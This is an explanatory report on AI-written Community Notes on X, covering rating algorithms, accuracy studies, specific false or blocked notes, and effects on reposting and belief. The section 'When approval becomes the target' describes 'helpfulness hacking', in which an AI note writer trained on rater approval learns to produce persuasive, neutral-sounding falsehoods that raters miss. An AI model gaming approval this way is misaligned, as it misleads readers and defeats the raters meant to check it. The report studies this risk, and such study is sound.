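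A hypothetical example shows why the bridging algorithm can't rule out either mistake. The example uses the scoring formula without penalties, an overall mean of 0.3, raters of average generosity, and rater factors of −1 and +1 for the two political sides. The helpfulness score is then 0.3 less than the average of the two sides' approval rates, and a note needs a score of 0.40 to reach the public.

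| Note | Approval on one side | Approval on the other side | Helpfulness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, and popular with one side only | 95% | 10% | 0.225 | Not shown |
| True, but unwelcome on one side | 95% | 30% | 0.325 | Not shown |
| False, but neutral and plausible | 85% | 80% | 0.525 | Shown |
| True and uncontroversial | 85% | 80% | 0.525 | Shown |

The formula uses only ratings, so it gives the plausible false note the same score as the uncontroversial true one. The true but unwelcome note would pass if 45% of the second side approved it, so a little over half of one side can block a note that nearly everyone on the other side accepts.

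The share of displayed notes that are accurate indicates how far readers can trust what they see, and corresponds to precision in a verdict benchmark. Recall corresponds to the share of accurate notes that X displays, which indicates how much the system misses. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### How accurate are the notes that raters approve?

The strongest evidence in favour of Community Notes comes from a 2024 *JAMA* article in which Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They found 97% of the notes entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues. Humans wrote these notes, because X did not admit the first AI writer until more than a year later.

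Other checks of human notes have produced lower figures. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, judges with fact-checking experience rated 59% of high-scoring human notes completely factual. Using an automated judge, Wu and colleagues found that about 75% of approved human notes on health had relevant sources and represented them correctly.

Differences in the subjects studied and the standards used to judge accuracy could explain much of this range. Evidence about vaccines is plentiful, which makes accurate notes easier to write, and Wu and colleagues' judge could fail a true statement because the linked source didn't support it. The 97% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to notes on a well-studied medical subject, but not to Community Notes as a whole.

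The accuracy of approved notes also doesn't prove that ratings reliably separate true notes from false ones. If nearly all proposed notes on a subject are accurate, a random selection will be mostly accurate too. A better test would compare approved notes with rejected ones. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that only about 5% of rejected human notes passed all their checks, compared with 73% of approved ones. However, one check was whether a model trained on past ratings predicted that the note would be rated helpful, so the comparison is partly circular.

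The closest expert figures for AI-written corrections come from the laboratory. Zhou and colleagues' judges found 74% of the texts by their AI system, MUSE, completely factual. This shows that AI-written corrections can be at least as accurate as high-scoring human notes, but MUSE did not have to keep to X's length limit. Journalists at CJR found numerous AI notes on X that were inaccurate or left out crucial context, but they didn't estimate how common such notes were.

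Li and Bakker's raters could tag a note as incorrect if they thought it was inaccurate. This tag made up 24.0% of the negative feedback on AI notes and 22.6% of that on human notes, but AI notes received less negative feedback overall. If the tag was equally common in every political group's negative ratings, left-leaning raters tagged AI notes as incorrect in about 4.3 of every 100 ratings, compared with 6.5 for human notes. For right-leaning raters, the figures would be 5.7 and 6.5.

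Raters therefore probably saw slightly fewer errors in the AI notes. But when they objected to a note, they were about as likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a person had written it. These ratings also measure only perceived errors. Raters may tag an accurate correction as incorrect because they believe the false rumour, or miss a real mistake because they trust the note.

### A false note that spread without approval

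In October 2025, the news channel MSNBC posted a video on X of a large crowd at that month's No Kings protest in Boston. The AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note stating that the video was from 2017. But according to CJR, both the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sources, confirmed that the video showed the October 2025 protest.

Here the footage was new and the note called it old, the reverse of the flooded airport example. The note never reached helpful status, but contributors could see it as a proposal, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the note and later deleted the post, and people publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. Sofia Rubinson, a senior editor at NewsGuard, could not remember an earlier case of a false note spreading by screenshot before it was fully rated.

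The usual success rates barely reflect this kind of harm. Even if raters had rejected the note, the AI writer's hit rate would have fallen by only one point, the same as for a harmless note that they found unnecessary.

The bot later corrected itself and posted a screenshot of its mistake. Mantzarlis counted more than a thousand notes by the bot that autumn, so one error doesn't show how accurate it was overall.

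CJR also describes AI notes that seemed not to account for the 2024 election result. One dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", and another called Trump a private citizen. A likely cause is that the model's training data predated his return to office and its search results didn't correct the assumption. Raters kept both notes from public display. These cases show that human raters can catch an AI writer's mistakes, but they don't show how many mistakes raters miss.

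### Accurate notes that never appear

On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed of results from the Los Angeles mayoral primary updated in two steps. It first added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, then a minute later added the votes for a second group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. But someone took a screenshot between the updates, and posts on X soon claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes.

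DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that made this claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Of the 60 notes, 51 correctly debunked the claim and linked to sources such as the county's official results. AI writers wrote 13 of the notes. None of the 60 reached helpful status.

The notes had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, a dashboard run by Toronto Metropolitan University, classified nearly all of them as lacking consensus rather than ratings. Low exposure therefore can't explain their failure, though it can explain why many of Li and Bakker's AI notes failed. Raters couldn't agree even though the evidence was public and the Trump administration's own federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false.

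Eight of the 60 notes supported the false claim that Pratt had received no votes, and none of those reached the public either. For this rumour, the lack of helpful status therefore gave almost no information about which notes were true.

X's Collaborative Notes tool made a subtler mistake on one of the most widely viewed posts. Its note, which cited NBC News and Wikipedia, confirmed that results had shown a batch with no additional votes for Pratt. DiResta explains that the tool had verified the screenshot instead of the claim people were making with it. News sites had briefly displayed those results, so checking whether the sources supported the note might not have caught the problem. Later versions of the note were accurate.

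DiResta concludes that one side can effectively veto a correction to a strongly partisan claim by refusing to accept it. The hypothetical scores above show that the algorithm can produce this result. But DiResta chose the rumour because its corrections had failed, so we can't tell from this case how common such failures are.

#### NewsGuard's 93.1%

NewsGuard tried to measure the problem more broadly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It reported that Community Notes had "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims" about the elections, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard had identified "dozens" of false posts, 13 of which had a public note. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, the sample contained 188 or 189 posts.

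The percentage appears to count posts, not separate claims, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes it that way. Many of those posts may repeat the same rumour. A separate NewsGuard tracker recorded 382 appearances of 27 false claims across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). If the sample of posts was similarly repetitive, a few disputes could account for most of the failures.

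EconoTimes also points out that AFP did not give the study's sample size, dates or method. The selection and timing of the posts matter because a search for false posts that are spreading widely could favour those without a note, and a post that was an hour old when NewsGuard checked it might have gained a note the next day.

NewsGuard's result shows that 93.1% of the false posts it found had no visible correction. Even with a perfect sample, it would not show that raters had rejected accurate notes on all of those posts. Some may have had no proposed note, and others may have had accurate notes with too few ratings. The percentage also isn't unusual for X, since Laprevotte cites an earlier finding that 91% of all posts with at least one proposed note never display any. The two figures aren't directly comparable because many of the posts behind the 91% figure may not need a note, but NewsGuard's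 result alone doesn't establish that election falsehoods are much less likely to display a note than other posts.

#### Earlier elections

A similar dispute took place in 2024, before X had any AI writers. Fortune (2024) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, found that accurate notes did not appear on 209 of 283 misleading posts about the US elections, or 74%. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes at X, replied that hundreds of notes had appeared on thousands of posts in the previous month. "It is because of their quality that notes are so effective," he said, according to Engadget's *X's Community Notes feature has one job*. Both could be right, because Coleman was defending the notes that X displayed and the centre was criticising X for failing to display others.

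Indicator examined a sample of posts from around Election Day that year. Only 29% of the posts that contained something to fact-check had a helpful note. Of the notes with helpful status, 67% were on such posts, so about a third had no checkable claim to correct. The second percentage is very rough because it is based on only 24 notes, but it shows another way in which helpfulness differs from accuracy.

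#### AI writers that specialise in politics

AI writers can increase the number of accurate notes, but they can't make raters agree on them. DiResta's bot, announced in October 2026, looks for note requests on posts about US elections. Several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's output, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

DiResta distinguishes election claims about voting rules from rumours about events that have just happened. An AI writer can usually check a claim about the rules, such as when polling places close, against an official website. A rumour, such as one about a video of a ballot worker doing something odd, is much harder to check. Some rumours turn out to be true, and someone with knowledge of the event has to explain it before a language model can tell. DiResta also warns that even an accurate, neutrally worded note may not be published.

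The journalist Alex Mahadevan built another political bot, which is linked to the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. It searches for fact-checks and primary sources that directly address a post's claim, and writes no note if it finds none. It also discards any draft in which the model has written a web address itself, because an earlier version invented links. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan expects the bot to get a low helpfulness rating because it writes about politics.

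### When approval becomes the target

Ratings are a better measure of accuracy when writers try to be accurate than when they try to get good ratings. Human writers can learn what raters like, but an AI system can learn this from millions of ratings and test every draft against a prediction of how people will respond.

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed training AI note writers with a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model first learns to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note. The system uses those predictions to estimate the note's score under the bridging algorithm. That estimate is the reward in training, so the AI writer becomes more likely to produce notes that people with different viewpoints would approve.

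In the same paper, Li and colleagues warn that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are not accurate. They expect the risk to grow as models improve, because a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that training would push AI notes towards a single bland style, and suggest rewarding some originality as well as predicted approval.

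A hypothetical example shows why ratings alone might not reveal the problem. A writer submits 100 notes, and raters approve every true note but also some of the false ones. After training on past ratings, the writer might make fewer errors of the kind that raters notice, or it might make its errors harder to notice:

| | Before training | Fewer noticeable errors | Errors harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
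| True notes, all approved | 90 | 97 | 90 |
| False notes that raters reject | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| False notes that raters approve | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Share of approved notes that are true | 97% | 97% | 92% |

The approval rate rises in both cases. The public sees seven more true notes and no more false ones in the first case, but five more false notes and no more true ones in the second. Someone would have to check the facts independently to tell which had happened.

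#### How X uses past ratings

X already trains its own AI note writer on raters' approval. According to Miller and colleagues, the specially trained Grok model learned from what people had previously found helpful. It needs only a brief prompt because training has already shaped how it researches and writes notes. X also uses ratings to filter the model's notes, decide which to delete and set submission quotas. One filter is more lenient when user demand for a note is high.

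Some parts of the system check facts more directly. The writing models can search the web and X, open pages and look at images, and they can decline to write a note if they don't find good enough sources. For posts with pictures or video, a note that fails a comparison between the post and the note's cited pages must pass three more comparisons in a row. This check could catch a mistake like the one in the MSNBC note, because a cited page showing other footage, from 2017, would not match the video in the post.

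These checks make it less likely that the system learns only to persuade. But Miller and colleagues evaluate the finished notes by their ratings, views and speed, without an independent measure of accuracy, so their results can't show whether training on approval made the notes more accurate, less accurate or just more agreeable.

De and colleagues describe how the earlier Supernotes system combined predicted approval with a separate filter that removed drafts that broke key principles of good fact-checking. The filter could reject a draft however high its predicted approval, but its accuracy depended on the model that applied it.

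Training on approval can also affect which posts get a note. X's selection model uses the text of a post and the author's history with Community Notes, so it could learn that notes on certain political claims rarely succeed. An AI writer that relied on it would then skip those posts, even when it could have written an accurate correction, and its record would not show the missing corrections. Miller and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

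### Is approval across viewpoints harder to game?

Defenders of Community Notes can reply that its helpfulness measure is much harder to exploit than ordinary popularity. R Street Institute points out that a partisan bloc could swing a simple majority vote to promote or suppress notes. Under the bridging algorithm, a writer who wants a false note published has to convince people who normally disagree with each other.

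The Los Angeles rumour supports the first half of this argument. It had millions of views and powerful supporters, but none of the notes endorsing it reached helpful status. Laprevotte's simulations of coordinated rating also suggest that a small group would find it hard to promote a note.

The protection against suppression is weaker. In the same simulations, hostile ratings removed published notes far more often than friendly ratings got pending notes published, because requiring broad agreement makes any note, true or false, easier to block than to publish.

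Bridging also doesn't help much with errors that people on both sides overlook. Wu and colleagues' automated judge may have been too strict about some of the approved health notes, but it probably found real faults in their sources that raters from both sides had missed. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters may both tend to rate notes without opening the links.

An AI writer trained on ratings could exploit that habit without the organised voting in R Street's argument. Such helpfulness hacking would involve honest raters who approve a note because it looks sound. A convincing note that cites a respectable source could win over both sides even if the source didn't support it. Cross-viewpoint approval therefore offers much less protection against neutral-sounding falsehoods than against partisan ones.

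Li and colleagues suggest using AI to help raters check the facts. One AI would attack a note by checking its sources and looking for evidence against it, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. This could expose a weak source that a rater would not have opened. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that these tools might make the same mistakes as the AI writers. For example, if both models failed to find the original of a photograph, their debate could persuade a rater to accept the wrong date.

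### What professional fact-checkers want

Professional fact-checkers share some of these concerns. In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries. Many liked the principle of Community Notes but not how it worked, and one called it "a good idea that has been badly implemented". They valued its reach and its coverage of local or emerging claims. They complained about uneven quality, anonymous contributors with no common standards, and notes that appear late or not at all on polarising subjects.

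The fact-checkers already used AI and thought it could help to draft notes, summarise evidence and find existing fact-checks. But they worried that it would invent sources, misunderstand local context and sound confident when it was wrong. Many wanted a human to supervise any AI that writes notes. X doesn't require anyone to check an AI note's facts before it goes to contributors, and the MSNBC note became public at that stage.

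Bozkurt and colleagues held the interviews between May and September 2025, mostly or entirely before AI notes appeared on X, so these opinions are not an evaluation of the current AI writers. Fact-checkers also have a professional interest in the outcome, because Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with a similar system. Their experience is still relevant to deciding which claims need an expert.

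Bozkurt and colleagues drew on the interviews to propose dividing the work by difficulty and risk. AI would help with drafting and sort the posts that users flag. Contributors would deal with simple claims, and professionals would investigate complex, highly contested or potentially harmful ones. For example, the old photograph of a flooded airport would go to contributors, and a rumour of a rigged election would go to professionals.

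However, more expert research would not have been enough to correct the Los Angeles rumour, because fact-checkers had already debunked it and the notes cited good evidence. Experts could have changed the outcome only if X had displayed their verdict without waiting for raters to agree. That would show readers more accurate corrections, but it would give up the cross-party approval that Li and colleagues consider the source of people's trust in the notes.

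## Do AI corrections change what readers believe or share?

Once a note appears on a misleading post on X, it cuts reposting by roughly half, but most of the reposting has usually happened by then. This evidence comes from before X allowed AI to write notes, and no study has yet separately measured how AI-written notes affect readers. In experiments, corrections from language models change what people believe, whether the model is right or wrong.

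### Raters and readers

Raters decide whether X displays a note, but corrections are meant to inform the far larger number of people who read the post. Researchers can learn little about those readers from ratings. If a contributor recognises the old photograph of the flooded airport and rates a note about it Helpful, researchers learn that the note satisfied someone who already knew the truth, but not whether it changed the mind of a reader who believed the photograph or stopped someone from reposting it.

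Miller and colleagues come slightly closer to measuring the effect on readers by counting views. In June 2026, notes by X's own AI writer received 55% of all views of notes with helpful status. A view means only that a note appeared on someone's screen, so the count doesn't show whether the person read or believed it.

### What happens to reposts after a note appears

People repost a post less as it ages, even without a note, so comparing reposts before and after a note would overstate the note's effect. Researchers have to estimate how often people would have reposted the post without the note.

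Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used synthetic control on about 40,000 posts from March to June 2023. This method compares each post that had a displayed note with a weighted combination of posts that didn't, chosen to match the post's engagement over time before the note appeared. The difference in engagement afterwards is the estimated effect of the note. On average, notes reduced reposts by an estimated 46.1% and likes by 44.1%, and reduced views by less.

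Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a larger collection of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that had a displayed note with similar posts that didn't, based on features such as the author's followers and the post's topic. Each matched post received an imaginary display time, copied from its partner. They then compared how much reposting slowed in the two groups, a design called difference-in-differences. In simplified form:

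**effect = (noted posts, after ÷ before) ÷ (matched posts, after ÷ before) − 1**

For example, if noted posts drop from 100 reposts an hour to 20 while matched posts drop from 100 to 50, the effect is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, a reduction of 60%. The actual estimate was a 61.2% reduction. The reduction was 36.3% in the first hour after display and 67.4% by the twelfth.

The two studies' headline figures differ, but their results are closer over the same months. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues covered, Chuai and colleagues' estimates range from 45.6% to 55.2%. Chuai and colleagues' average over their longer period is higher because the effect grew after the program's launch.

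Neither team could assign notes at random. The matched posts resembled the noted ones in author and topic, but some may have had no displayed note because they were accurate, and accurate posts may spread differently. A news report that exposed a false claim could also both persuade raters to approve a note and discourage people from sharing the post. Chuai and colleagues found no meaningful difference in trend between the groups before the notes appeared. Their result also held when they allowed the trends to diverge afterwards by twice the largest earlier difference.

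*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that, in X's own tests during the pilot, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely than those who didn't to like or repost misleading posts.

The reduction was almost the same among left-leaning (62.5%) and right-leaning (62.6%) reposters. It was smaller among people who had interacted with the post's author before (58.6%) than among those who hadn't (68.2%). Notes also had less effect on posts by accounts with many followers and on posts about politics or health.

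Chuai and colleagues found that displayed notes with higher helpfulness scores reduced reposting more, which is some evidence that ratings predict readers' behaviour. But notes with high scores may be on less divisive claims, which people might give up more easily. We therefore can't use the slightly higher helpfulness scores of Li and Bakker's AI notes to calculate how many reposts they would prevent.

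Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the 0.40 threshold for display with posts whose notes scored just below it. These posts should be similar except for whether the note was displayed, so a jump in deletions at the threshold is good evidence that the note caused it. The odds that the author deleted the post were 94.3% higher above the threshold. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, that would raise the share to about 18%. However, a correction may not change an author's later habits, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

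### Why late notes prevent few reposts

A note can only prevent reposts that haven't happened yet:

**total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after display**

If three quarters of a post's reposts come before the note, a 61% reduction in the rest prevents only about 15% of the total. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes reduced a post's total reposts over its first 36 hours by 14.9%, averaged across posts. The combined number of reposts fell by 19%, from a predicted average of 2,222 per noted post to 1,792.

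On average, noted posts reached half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours, but the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. In a simulation, displaying every note two hours after its post reduced total reposts by 52.3%. Notes displayed after more than 24 hours made no statistically clear difference to the total.

Timing can also explain why an earlier study of the program's expansion found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts. That study measured total engagement, including engagement from before the notes appeared.

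Some readers will have seen a correction in the replies before they see a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts, which found that 99.3% of the misleading posts received debunking replies within two hours, while notes took about 24 hours on average. But readers have to open the replies to see these corrections, whereas X puts a displayed note directly under the post.

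### What this implies for AI notes

Both studies of reposting use data that end more than a year before the first AI note. Li and Bakker measured ratings, and Miller and colleagues measured status, speed and views. The reposting figures therefore show how a displayed note can affect reposting, but not whether an AI note has a larger or smaller effect than a human one.

AI notes could most plausibly have a larger effect by appearing sooner. X's AI writer now often proposes a note before anyone else does, although Li and Bakker's AI notes usually came later than the human notes. An early draft helps readers only if raters also approve it early, so faster writing can remove only part of the delay.

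Readers' attitudes to AI may matter less than raters' attitudes, because raters can see the AI label, while readers who see only the note under a post may not learn that an AI wrote it.

### Experiments on belief

Reposts can fall without anyone changing their mind. A reader might still believe the photograph of the flooded airport but decide not to share it because the note would make them look foolish. Experimenters can ask people directly what they believe.

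DeVerna, Yan and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments on AI fact-checks (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023). They showed 40 real political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other half whether they would share it. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, human fact-checks, ChatGPT's answers, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's answers.

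The model, ChatGPT 3.5, was good at recognising false headlines but bad at confirming true ones:

| | ChatGPT judged it true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT judged it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 percentage points. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them, a change that could be due to chance.

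ChatGPT's fact checks did some harm that the average does not show. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. The first estimate comes from only four headlines and the second from only two, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The comparison with human fact-checks doesn't show that people ignore AI corrections. Most of the human fact-checks' benefit came from true headlines, which participants believed 15.6 points more often. ChatGPT correctly confirmed only three of those headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same benefit.

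#### Newer models

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans used a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. One version relied on left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning view, while the other relied on right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning view. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned the chatbot about them, and then rated their trust again.

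Correct answers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. This difference mattered only for true headlines from the other side, which gained less trust if the chatbot was also from that side. Trust also changed after wrong or inconclusive answers, which suggests that even a more accurate model can mislead people when it makes a mistake.

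He and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the conversation, but had no control group that rated the headlines twice without the chatbot. Some of the change could therefore come from rating a headline again or from going along with the task. Participants also had to question the chatbot about every headline, while a reader on X can ignore a note.

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), participants who received replies tailored to them by a language model moved further towards the truth than a control group that didn't. A note on X can't be tailored this way because everyone sees the same text.

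#### The name on the correction

In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested whether the named source of a correction matters. In September 2025, 1,450 American Republicans used a simulated social media feed with fictional posts that contained real statements by Donald Trump. Misleading posts had either no label or a label credited at random to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

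Participants liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts. Labels credited to AI reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, and labels credited to other users by 2.1. Labels credited to fact-checkers reduced it by one point, which was not statistically significant. Republicans responded to labels credited to AI about as well as to those credited to other users, but the experiment tested the effect of the credited source, not the quality of AI writing.

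An effect of 2.3 points is about 4% of the original engagement, much smaller than the reduction in reposts on X. The measures differ, since the experiment also counts comments that criticise a post as engagement. Participants also didn't risk embarrassing themselves in front of real followers.

*Trust the crowd* reports that crowdsourced corrections reduced confidence in false claims about homelessness as much as expert fact-checks did.

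Zhou and colleagues' experiment is still the closest comparison of AI and human wording. The AI system's corrections changed beliefs and the human notes had no significant effect, but the AI corrections could be longer than notes on X.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Readers on X can check a post without waiting for a note. They can reply to it, tag Grok and ask "is this true?", and the chatbot usually answers in public within seconds. Indicator reports that this question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X introduced the feature. Perplexity has offered a similar chatbot account on X.

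In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

#### How often the answers match those of fact-checkers

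On 100 posts, Grok's public answers agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so an answer that differs from one fact-checker's isn't necessarily wrong. The versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public account did, at a rate not clearly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

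*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later version of the study with a larger sample of 188 posts, found that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On this evidence, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker would, but this is a loose standard because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other.

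On posts that both chatbots had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. Breaking news is especially hard to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers from Grok in the first days of the conflict. All these results come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the current Grok's accuracy.

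#### Effects on belief and reach

Renault and colleagues also tested the effect of such answers on 1,592 Americans. The answers made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity. A chatbot's reputation can therefore limit whom it persuades, even when its answer is good.

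The effect on X's readers also depends on how many of them see the answer. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. They classified 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something and 36.6% as requests for information. They also cite Mei and colleagues (2026), who found the same two purposes to be the most common. In the *Asking Grok* sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once.

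A displayed Community Note reaches everyone who sees the post, so one wrong note can mislead far more readers than a typical wrong answer from Grok. But raters must approve a note before it is displayed, while Grok's answers appear without anyone's approval. Community Notes also gives researchers verdicts from many users with different viewpoints. To judge Grok's answers, researchers have had to hire fact-checkers or compare the answers with another model's.

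Grok covers many more posts than Community Notes does. In a sample of requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found 29,294 original posts that users had asked Grok to check. Only 3.3% of these posts had a displayed note, and 84.4% had no proposed note. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, which X requires for every AI note.

It isn't clear whether asking Grok leads people to write fewer Community Notes. A paper by He and colleagues cites an early version of Renault and colleagues' study as linking the arrival of the chatbots to lower use of Community Notes. But Bobek and colleagues found that questions to Grok about a post did not predict later Community Notes activity. Neither finding establishes cause and effect.

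#### Confirming that a post is true

Grok can also rate a post as accurate when a reader doubts it. Of the 19,042 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. This percentage is based on Grok's own verdicts, but Perplexity's search model agreed with 84.2% of a sample of the "true" verdicts that it could check.

Community Notes can't do this for readers, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors had still written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, but only other contributors can see such notes.
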